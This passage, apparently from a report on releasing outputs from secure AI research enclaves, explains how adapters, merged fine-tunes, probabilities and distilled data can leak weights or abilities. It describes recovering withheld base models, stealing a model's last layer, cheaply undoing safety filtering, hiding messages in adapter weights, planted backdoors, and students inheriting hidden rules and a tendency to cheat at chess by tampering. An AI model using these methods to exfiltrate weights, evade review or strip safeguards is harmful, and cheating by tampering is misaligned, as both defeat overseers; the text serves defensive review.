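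A laboratory could choose a threshold by convention, as enclaves did when they settled on 5 or 10 people. For example, it might refuse any artifact that closes more than a quarter of the gap on one test. But another laboratory could reasonably use a different test or measure the money saved instead, and the two could reach opposite decisions about the same file without either reviewer making a mistake.

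## Fine-tuned weights and adapters as outputs

Reviewers can use algebra to work out how much of the base model an adapter contains, so reviewers at two laboratories should be able to agree on that even if they disagree about whether the adapter gives away too much ability. It is harder to find out what the adapter does, or what others could do with it after more training.

### What the files contain

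Fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W into W + ΔW, where ΔW is a matrix of changes the same size as W. If a researcher trains every weight, the changes can take any form. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) suspected that adapting a model to a new task requires a much simpler change, so they designed LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to allow only simple changes. It has become a very popular type of adapter.

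"Simple" here means low rank. In a matrix of rank 16, every row is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows. LoRA stores the change as a product, ΔW = BA, where A contains those 16 rows and B contains how much of each to use. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, a rank-16 adapter has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, even though the full rank was as high as 12,288. Using a rank of four and adapters on only two kinds of matrix reduced the file a researcher had to save from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

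The adapter file doesn't contain W. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so neither starts with any of the base model's values, and W stays fixed throughout. The finished adapter depends on W because training adjusted it to work with that matrix, but the adapter's 131,072 numbers are too few to determine the 16.8 million in W.

One exception is PiSSA, a variant that Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) mention in *W2T*. It takes the adapter's starting values from the most important components of the base model's own matrices, so an adapter trained this way could reveal part of W. A dishonest researcher could also copy W into adapter files directly, and 128 files of this size would hold the whole matrix. Crude copies would probably ruin the model's answers, so a reviewer could detect them by running the model with the adapter.

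A merged fine-tune, W + BA, reveals almost all of the base model. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on conversations. Their figures imply that a typical weight in the matrices they adapted changed by only about 0.00005.

If a researcher asks to release a merged file, the host's reviewer can subtract W from it. If the remainder has rank 16, as stated in the researcher's memo, the reviewer can factor it into B and A and release those instead. Anyone allowed to use the base model can then rebuild the merged file by adding the product BA to W.

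### Recovering the base from several fine-tunes

Someone who has several merged fine-tunes of a secret model may be able to work out its original weights exactly, without seeing any of the adapter files. A small example shows why. Three researchers start from the same secret matrix, and each of them changes a single row, which is the simplest kind of rank-1 change:

| | Secret original | Fine-tune 1 | Fine-tune 2 | Fine-tune 3 |
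|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5, 2, 7 | **6, 2, 9** | 5, 2, 7 | 5, 2, 7 |
| Row 2 | 1, 8, 4 | 1, 8, 4 | **3, 8, 3** | 1, 8, 4 |
| Row 3 | 6, 3, 9 | 6, 3, 9 | 6, 3, 9 | **7, 1, 9** |

An outsider with only the first two fine-tunes can see that rows 1 and 2 differ but can't tell which version of each is original. With the third fine-tune, the outsider can identify the original rows, because two of the three files now agree on each row.

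Real adapters change every row, so the outsider can't just look for rows that agree. But the changes still have low rank. If two fine-tunes are W₁ = W + M₁ and W₂ = W + M₂, subtracting them gives

W₁ − W₂ = M₁ − M₂.

Subtracting one file from the other cancels out the secret matrix and leaves the difference between two rank-16 changes, which has a rank of at most 32. Two unrelated matrices of this size would normally differ by a matrix of rank 4,096, so the outsider can tell that the files have the same base. The outsider can also estimate each adapter's rank by comparing enough pairs. Horwitz and colleagues did this without error in hundreds of combinations.

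The outsider then looks for one matrix W that differs from every fine-tune by a low-rank matrix. In symbols, the problem is to minimise

Σ ‖Wᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², where each Mᵢ has a rank of at most r.

Horwitz and colleagues solve it by repeating a few steps:

1. Take the average of all the fine-tunes as a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each fine-tune, and keep the rank-r matrix that best matches what is left. This is an estimate of that fine-tune's adapter.
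3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its fine-tune and average the results to get a better guess at W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops improving.

The method needs no training data and never runs the model. On a cluster of desktop graphics cards, it recovered Mistral-7B's weights in under five minutes. The table gives the typical error per weight, calculated from the errors that Horwitz and colleagues report:

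| Model | Fine-tunes used | Error if one fine-tune stands in for the base | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT) | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Image generator (Stable Diffusion) | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on conversations | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on human preferences | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public website where hobbyists share them, so the attack doesn't depend on fine-tunes made for the purpose. Averaging the fine-tunes without the later steps was hardly better than using one of them.

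This resembles differencing, except that the secret is in what the files have in common rather than in how they differ. In both cases, the reviewer has to consider earlier releases as well as the current file.

For a laboratory that wants to keep its parameter values secret, the first merged release causes most of the damage, because even one merged file is very close to the original. Exact recovery matters more when the fine-tuning was meant to remove a behavior. A developer might publish several versions trained to refuse dangerous requests and withhold the version without that training. Someone could then reconstruct the withheld version from the published ones.

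The attack has been shown to work only on LoRA fine-tunes. Horwitz and colleagues think models in which every weight has changed are probably the hardest case. As of 2024, they knew of no developer that had published several versions of a model with safety training done by LoRA. They also knew of no defence against the attack.

An enclave can defend against this attack by releasing adapters and never merged models. The attack requires files that contain W + M, and an adapter contains only M, so releasing more adapters wouldn't help an attacker. The rule must have no exceptions, because anyone with a single merged model and its adapter could recover W by subtraction. Hu and colleagues recommend the same subtraction for quickly switching a model from one task to another.

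### Reading what a change does

Even if an adapter contains nothing of W, the reviewer needs to know what it does to the model. She can calculate the change in every weight, but the result is millions of unlabelled numbers. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether an AI model could interpret them.

In Bulut's experiment, a company receives a fine-tuned model from a supplier who may have planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because the company doesn't know the phrase. But the company has the original model and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. An enclave's reviewer would be in much the same position, with the researcher's memo serving as the brief.

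A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before it writes the next one. Bulut wrote a script that scores parts of the weight change in a similar way, without running any text through the model, and produces a one-page list of the tokens that the change affects most. The script also compares the change with those in several known clean fine-tunes, because some tokens are affected by any fine-tuning. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then reads the page, the brief and six example tasks, and estimates the probability that the fine-tuned model does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover. A probability above 50% counts as a flag.

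Bulut fine-tuned 1,520 versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a secret phrase made the code contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". One page showed that the change from fine-tuning favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". This happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

For comparison, Astra also read pages from a simple test that does run the model. In this test, the original and fine-tuned models each read the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that fine-tuning made at least twice as likely. Astra flagged these numbers of models:

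| | Reading the weight change | Running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tunes with the backdoor | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Adapters with the backdoor | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Astra did impressively well on full fine-tunes, describing the change correctly in all 40 cases. When Bulut removed the rows of the page that showed the backdoor, Astra flagged none of the 47, but it flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. It flagged only one when the brief said that the new address was intended. Astra was therefore using the right evidence and comparing it with the brief, as a reviewer would want.

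The method failed completely on adapters, the files an enclave would most like to release. Bulut's adapters changed only the model's attention matrices, which control how it combines information from different parts of a text. The half of the page that showed the backdoor most clearly covers a different component, so it was empty for adapters. The other half listed some form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48. A better script might do better, and Bulut doesn't conclude that adapters are unreadable.

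Running the model revealed the backdoor in adapters even though nobody used the secret phrase. The backdoor also made "invalid" slightly more likely on ordinary prompts, and comparing the model with the original showed this increase. A host can easily make this comparison because it has both models.

Neither method is a general test for hidden behaviour. Given the weights of full fine-tunes, Astra found 14 of 16 redirects to another new address, but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Another AI model proposed two more kinds of harmful change, and Astra flagged 2 of 16 examples. A short rule-based script reading the same pages found as many of the main backdoors as Astra, but it also flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. A small check on a model with a billion parameters flagged all 9 backdoors and none of the 27 clean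 models, but restricted models are likely to be much larger.

Bulut also didn't test the method against an attacker who knew it and tried to evade it. A researcher at an enclave would probably know roughly how the review worked. This matters less if the enclave assumes that its researchers are honest, as output checkers usually do, and the review is then mainly useful for finding side effects the researcher hadn't noticed. The review shouldn't give a host much confidence about someone trying to hide something.

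### Other ways to classify adapters

Bulut describes several other methods from 2025 and 2026. Some are classifiers that learn to recognise harmful adapters from labelled examples. The host would first have to collect examples of the harm it is worried about, which is difficult if that harm is a new ability. One audit looks for edits that stop a model from refusing requests, but its weight check responds to any low-rank change, so it would flag every LoRA adapter.

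Egler, Schulman and Carlini gave an AI agent access to the fine-tuning data and to the original and fine-tuned models. An enclave could provide nearly the same access. The agent flagged the model in 56.2% of its audits of eight harmful fine-tunes, at a threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate on five harmless ones.

In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect each model's weights and run it. They flagged 73% and 56%, respectively, of 114 models with planted backdoors. Among 103 ordinary public models, Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. This low false-alarm rate is not much help to a reviewer who has to decide whether to clear a file, because Astra never concluded that a model was clean.

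Han and colleagues tried to predict what an adapter can do from its weights alone. They first had to deal with the fact that the same change can have many different B and A. If G is any invertible 16 × 16 matrix, then

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA,

so two files can have completely different numbers and exactly the same effect. Han and colleagues convert each adapter to a standard form that depends only on the product, then train a neural network on a large collection of adapters whose abilities they have measured.

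The network predicted new adapters' scores on a science test with an average error of about 0.3 percentage points, but it had learned from many adapters trained for that same test on the same base model. When Han and colleagues used it to find adapters for similar tasks, it scored 99 out of 100 on a harder science test but only 25 on mathematics, where comparing the raw numbers scored 33. A host could probably use such a network to screen for an ability it already knows how to measure, but not for one it hasn't thought of.

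A dishonest researcher could choose G to carry a hidden message, with up to 256 numbers for each rank-16 matrix, and the adapter would work exactly as before. The host could erase that message by converting every adapter to standard form before release, and honest researchers would lose nothing. A message hidden in the product BA itself would survive, though putting one there also changes what the adapter does.

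### What adapters reveal about their training data

Han and colleagues also show that an adapter's weights can reveal what kind of data it learned from. They trained adapters for an image generator on photographs of celebrities who shared certain facial features, then predicted those features from the weights. Given one adapter whose training photographs had a feature and one whose photographs didn't, their method would rank the two correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 74% for birds with certain traits and only 61% for text that expressed certain emotions.

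This reveals something about the dataset as a whole, such as whether its photographs show people with a certain feature, but doesn't identify anyone. Membership inference is a separate risk, so if the researcher trained her adapter on patients' letters, the reviewer has to consider the patients' confidentiality as well as the laboratory's interest in W.

The laboratory may not be the right organisation to do both. It knows the base model, but the hospital that supplied the letters knows which patients have unusual records and may not let the laboratory see the letters. Running the attacks properly requires both the model and the letters, so the two organisations would have to agree in advance where to test the adapter and who can refuse its release.

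### Training after release

A reviewer can test a fine-tuned model for a dangerous ability and find nothing, but anyone who receives the complete weights can train them further. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few hundred steps of training can restore an ability that a developer removed after the main training run. Filtering the dangerous material out of the original training data is more durable, because the model never learns it.

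The best evidence for filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters to keep out knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than other safeguards had withstood, but they could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt.

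Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), studied protein language models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict the effects of mutations, but the models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have cited the filtering of pretraining data as a justification, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

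The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the training data. Among the unfiltered models, the largest was much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. With the same increase in size, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

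However, most of the effect came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses, which include HIV. Filtering hardly affected mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. These are the amounts of computation that fully restored the models' ability to predict missing parts of viral sequences, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), with the cost at $4 per hour for an H100, a chip widely used for AI:

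| Parameters | Computation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The original training of the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Undoing the filter therefore took at most about 0.4% as much computation. The restored model did about as well as the unfiltered one on viral proteins, and only slightly worse on other proteins than it had before the filter was undone.

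Checking the data people use for further training wouldn't fully solve this problem. A filtered model closed 63% of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another after the researchers trained it only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed.

These results don't really contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, because filtering can be durable compared with other safeguards and still be cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. Finding the 300 million tokens of suitable text needed to do this to a language model could well be harder than paying for the computation, whereas most of the relevant protein sequences are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly argues that filtering deters or slows people but doesn't block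 them if both the data and the weights are public. It also warns that AI systems can help people remove such safeguards, so a lack of technical skill is becoming less of an obstacle.

Some attacks may not require fine-tuning. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that filtered biological models can still contain useful signals about dangerous tasks. Researchers extracted these signals with a linear probe, a very simple calculation applied to the model's internal activations.

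In the AISI study, the researchers trained each model only once, used a single design, and measured performance on viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, though it would have to rise a great deal to deter a well-funded group.

Before approving a complete model for release, a reviewer could try this kind of attack herself, spending a fixed amount, perhaps a few thousand dollars, on training the model to recover the ability that worries her. If she succeeded, she would know that others could do it for that price or less. If she failed, the result would reassure her only about people with similar data, skill and money, and only until someone found a cheaper method.

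An adapter is much easier to control if the only copy of the base model is on the host's server. People who download the adapter can then train the combined model only inside the enclave, where the host can monitor the work and review the result before it leaves. A test of the adapter's abilities therefore remains useful after release, as long as nobody outside has the base weights.

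## Distilled models and generated data as outputs

A host that keeps the base model on its own server can still control an adapter after releasing it. The host loses that control with a distilled model, which runs without the base model. The host also cannot control a model that a stranger trains on released answers, and may never find out that such a model exists.

### From teacher to student

Suppose a researcher wants a small model that solves chemistry problems nearly as well as the restricted one. She can make it by distillation in four steps:

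1. Collect a large set of chemistry questions.
2. Have the restricted model, the teacher, answer them.
3. Throw out the answers that are wrong or badly formatted.
4. Train the small model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

This is hard-label distillation, in which the student sees only the teacher's text. In soft-label distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it didn't write. When asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher writes only "Canberra", but its probabilities might be 90% for Canberra, 8% for Sydney and 1% for Melbourne. From these, the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible.

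Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) describe a further variant, on-policy distillation, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for what should come next at every position. When they used this method to pass on a preference for an animal, a few hundred texts used repeatedly had about 90% of the effect of 20,000 different texts.

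On-policy distillation requires the teacher model throughout training, so a researcher could do it only inside the enclave. She would then ask to take out the finished student model, which a reviewer can test. If she asked to take out the teacher's answers instead, the reviewer would have to predict what models later trained on them might learn.

Researchers disagree about how much a student model learns from its teacher. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI services, cites an earlier finding that imitation mostly transfers style and rarely factual accuracy or ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, distillation substantially improved students' coding, reasoning and use of software tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a commercial interest in treating distillation as a serious threat,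 but it also has unusually good means of measuring its effects.

One likely reason for the difference is that newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that this reasoning can contain information the final answer leaves out, and that it helps others reproduce the model's abilities. A worked solution shows a student model how to reach an answer, while the answer alone may teach it only what a good answer looks like. Reviewers should therefore be more careful with reasoning than with final answers.

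A distilled model may not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic says that Claude's protections against misuse don't transfer when another company distills it. According to Anthropic's research, a distilled model can also gain dangerous abilities from answers that contain little about the dangerous subject.

### Why size is a poor guide

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each contain a billion tokens, or about 4 GB of text. An airlock that blocked any export over 10 GB would stop the weights but let through about 2.5 million answers.

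A limit on output size protects the parameter values. A 4 GB file can hold at most about 3% as much information as the 140 GB of weights, just as 100 counts can't encode a secret for each of 3,000 people. But a student model doesn't need the teacher's parameter values, because it learns its own during training.

These are rough sizes for some files a researcher might ask to take out, assuming answers of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000:

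| File | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The complete 70-billion-parameter model | 140 GB |
| The same model compressed to 4 bits per weight | 35 GB |
| A student with 1 billion parameters | 2 GB |
| 1,000,000 answers as text | 4 GB |
| 10,000 answers as text | 40 MB |
| 10,000 answers with the 32 likeliest tokens at each step | 2 GB |
| 10,000 answers with every token's probability at each step | 2,000 GB |
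| Right-or-wrong marks for 10,000 answers | 1 KB |

The 10,000 answers take up about as much space as an adapter, or 14 times as much as the whole model, depending on how many probabilities the researcher saves with them. Sorting requests by file size would therefore be almost useless to a reviewer.

The US data centers limit the number of estimates rather than bytes, usually to 5,000 per sample. That amounts to about 8 KB of information, and a million answers contain roughly half a million times as much. A limit that strict would rule out most research on language models, because that research often involves reading what the models write.

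The centers can also base their limit on the number of people whose information they are protecting, but there is no comparable number for an ability. How many answers a student model needs to learn an ability depends on what it can already do, how hard the subject is, and how good the answers are. A limit that was safe against last year's public models might be too high for this year's, which start out more capable.

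A host could still count tokens and use the total to decide which requests to review more closely, much as the US centers send requests over their limits to the Disclosure Review Board. Tokens are a better unit than answers because an answer can be anything from a single word to a long proof. The host would also need stricter limits on reasoning and probabilities, and almost no limits on right-or-wrong marks.

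### What probabilities reveal about the weights

Probabilities can also reveal some of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries to the company's public service.

In its last step, a language model multiplies a fairly short list of internal numbers by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, calculates 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers. The scores therefore can't vary freely, and the pattern in them depends on W.

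A tiny model with three tokens and one internal number, g, has the last layer W = (2, 1, 3), so its scores are always (2g, g, 3g). An outsider who sees the scores (4, 2, 6) for one prompt and (10, 5, 15) for another can infer that the model has only one internal number, because the two lists are multiples of each other. The outsider also learns that W's entries are in the ratio 2:1:3, but can't tell whether W is (2, 1, 3) or (4, 2, 6).

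The full attack works the same way. If the model has h internal numbers, an attacker collects the lists of scores for slightly more than h prompts. After the first h lists, each new list is a weighted sum of the earlier ones, which reveals h. The attacker can also calculate WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix that corresponds to the uncertainty about scale in the small example.

OpenAI's service gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues used this option to bring the other tokens into the top five, a few at a time.

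The attack cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. It revealed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 to find the hidden dimension of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, a much more widely used model. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost about $2,000, but they didn't do it.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA model, it has about 262 million entries, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The result matters because it showed that outsiders could recover exact parameters from a service that was supposed to reveal none.

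In response, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), some other companies, but not all, have since removed the option to adjust scores. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes slightly altering the scores to hide how many internal numbers the model uses. Carlini and colleagues had also considered adding noise, but warned that it could make the model less useful.

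These fixes don't help inside an enclave, where a researcher with access to the weights can save every score directly. The researcher studying why a model gives wrong answers so confidently might well save them, because probabilities are her data. For a model with 8,192 internal numbers, complete scores for about 6,000 words of text would be enough to recover the last layer, apart from G.

The attack requires at least h scores for each prompt, but the researcher may need only the probability of the answer the model gave. If so, a reviewer can prevent the attack without spoiling the study by limiting the release to that one number per answer. This restriction is much like merging categories in a table. The attack is one of the few risks from model outputs that a reviewer can check for by counting the scores in a release.

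### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. A reviewer who reads a set of answers therefore can't always tell what a student could learn from it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with public weights. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and kept 10,000. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these numbers, without the instruction about the animal. They asked this copy 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

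Before training, 8.9% of the model's replies mentioned wolves. After it had trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure was 50.4%.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. The 50.4% came from an adapter of rank 32, while rank 4 gave 9.1%. The student also had to see the same introductory instructions in training and in the test, and the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they removed them from the test. A love of dolphins didn't transfer at any rank, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. They therefore called the effect an artifact of LoRA, the common type of adapter.

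Tang and colleagues later found the effect without adapters, in a much smaller model with 160 million parameters, so "artifact" seems too strong. They also tested how similar the teacher and student have to be. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, and counted how many of the other students liked the target animal more than every control did:

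| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

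The effect is therefore strong between copies of one model and weak between different models. It is still real in the last row, where 774 student models beat every control, since chance alone would produce more than 229 only about one time in 20.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose both models start from weights θ, and the teacher then acquires a trait through a small change, Δ. On any given prompts, the change shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by

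δ = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. To see whether δ points in the same direction as Δ, multiply the two together:

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. Learning to imitate the teacher's lists of numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in general, including towards its preference for wolves. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument fails. Even when the argument holds, the movement may be too small to notice, which fits the uneven results.

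It is less clear what in the data carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that most of the effect comes from the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier researchers destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5–36% in another. A host that shuffled or rewrote the data before release couldn't be sure it had removed the trait.

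*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) describes changing a model's stated favourite animal without using a teacher model. Long and Paulo trained the model on truly random numbers, skipping those they predicted would push it away from a chosen animal. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that someone reading the training data may find little sign of its effect on a model.

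### Abilities and hidden rules

A reviewer wouldn't worry much about a preference for wolves. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more useful or dangerous traits can pass in the same way, again with a teacher and student made from the same base model.

A teacher model was trained to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from the base model's 27.3% to 95.2%. It then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and anything that mentioned counting or spelling was removed. A student trained on the remaining answers got 59.8% of the counting questions right. In an earlier version of the experiment, a control student trained on the base model's own answers to the same instructions had stayed at 26.6%.

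The researchers also tried to distill an ability that the base model lacked completely, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student gained this ability only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens. When it trained on the text alone, it learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

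In another experiment, the teacher had a hidden rule to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences followed the rule for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never answered in French otherwise. A tendency to cheat at chess by tampering with the game also passed to students through number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

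In every experiment the student did worse than its teacher, and Dubiński and colleagues adjusted the training to strengthen some of the effects. They show that such transfer is possible, but not how often it happens unintentionally.

### What a reviewer can do about it

Reading the data is still worthwhile because it can reveal a dangerous procedure or a private person's address, but it can't establish that the data are harmless to train on. For example, a reviewer could read all 11,000 of the letter-counting teacher's answers without finding any mention of letters.

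The risk depends mostly on who has the base model. If a laboratory trained its restricted model from scratch and nobody outside has a copy, outsiders can train only different models on the released answers, and any hidden transfer will probably be weak. Ordinary distillation still works, because it relies on the content of the answers.

The risk is greater if the laboratory made its restricted model by fine-tuning a public one. Anyone can then download the public model and train it on the released answers, the setup Dubiński and colleagues tested. The laboratory might be protecting an ability it added in fine-tuning, and training on answers about an unrelated subject, such as cooking, could transfer some of that ability. A reviewer should therefore ask where the restricted model came from before deciding how much unrelated text to release.

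The host could also test the data by training one copy of the base model on them and a control copy on the base model's own answers to the same prompts. If the first copy improved at the ability the host wants to protect, the reviewer would have good reason to refuse. This test works only for traits the host thinks to measure. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify traits from the student's adapter without seeing the data, which might help with traits the host didn't think to measure. But Bulut's method for reading weight changes found nothing in adapters, so a host should first try any such method on known examples.

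### Distilling a model after suppressing an ability

Distillation can also fail to pass on an ability. When developers make a finished model "unlearn" an ability, a little further training usually restores it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the ability comes back much more slowly in a student distilled from such a model.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used standard methods to suppress its Korean. They trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. They then trained both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The original model relearned Korean quickly, while the new model took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never seen Korean. The results were similar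 when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract.

Another of their experiments explains why. They trained the bilingual model to imitate a model that had never been trained on Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the same teacher. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the randomly initialized one learned it. Its weights had kept most of its Korean ability, although its answers no longer showed it.

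A reviewer needs to know whether the researcher started the student from random weights or from a copy of the restricted model, because an ordinary test can't tell the two resulting models apart. The host can check by comparing the student's weights with the original's, and can also try to retrain the ability.

These results fit with subliminal learning, in which hidden traits pass easily when the student starts from the teacher's own base model. Lee and colleagues' students started from random weights instead. But Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between models with different starting weights, so a random start makes hidden transfer unlikely but does not rule it out.

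Distilling into a new model takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly scrambling the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as robust as a new model trained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computation.

Even so, the method can't be expected to do better than filtering. Maiwald and colleagues undid the filtering of a protein model with 3 billion parameters for less than $80. Most of Lee and colleagues' models were also very small, and Korean is easier to separate from English than dangerous chemistry is from ordinary chemistry. A student model made this way is much safer to release than a fine-tuned copy of the original, but the reviewer should still find out how much it costs to restore the removed ability.

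### Distillation outside the laboratory

Companies already distill each other's models on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be about 0.6 GB of text.

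Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a normal technique that AI companies regularly use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected to the false accounts and the lack of permission. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including one by Alibaba with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the total in the February report. The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on Chinese firms' distillation of American models, which names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures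 if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

Anthropic identified the companies largely from its own account records, which outsiders can't examine, though the agencies' advisory supports its main claims. Both sources are stronger evidence of how much data the companies collected than of how much their models learned from it.

Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that by October, new defences had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. A 99 percent cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave 1.5 million exchanges, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

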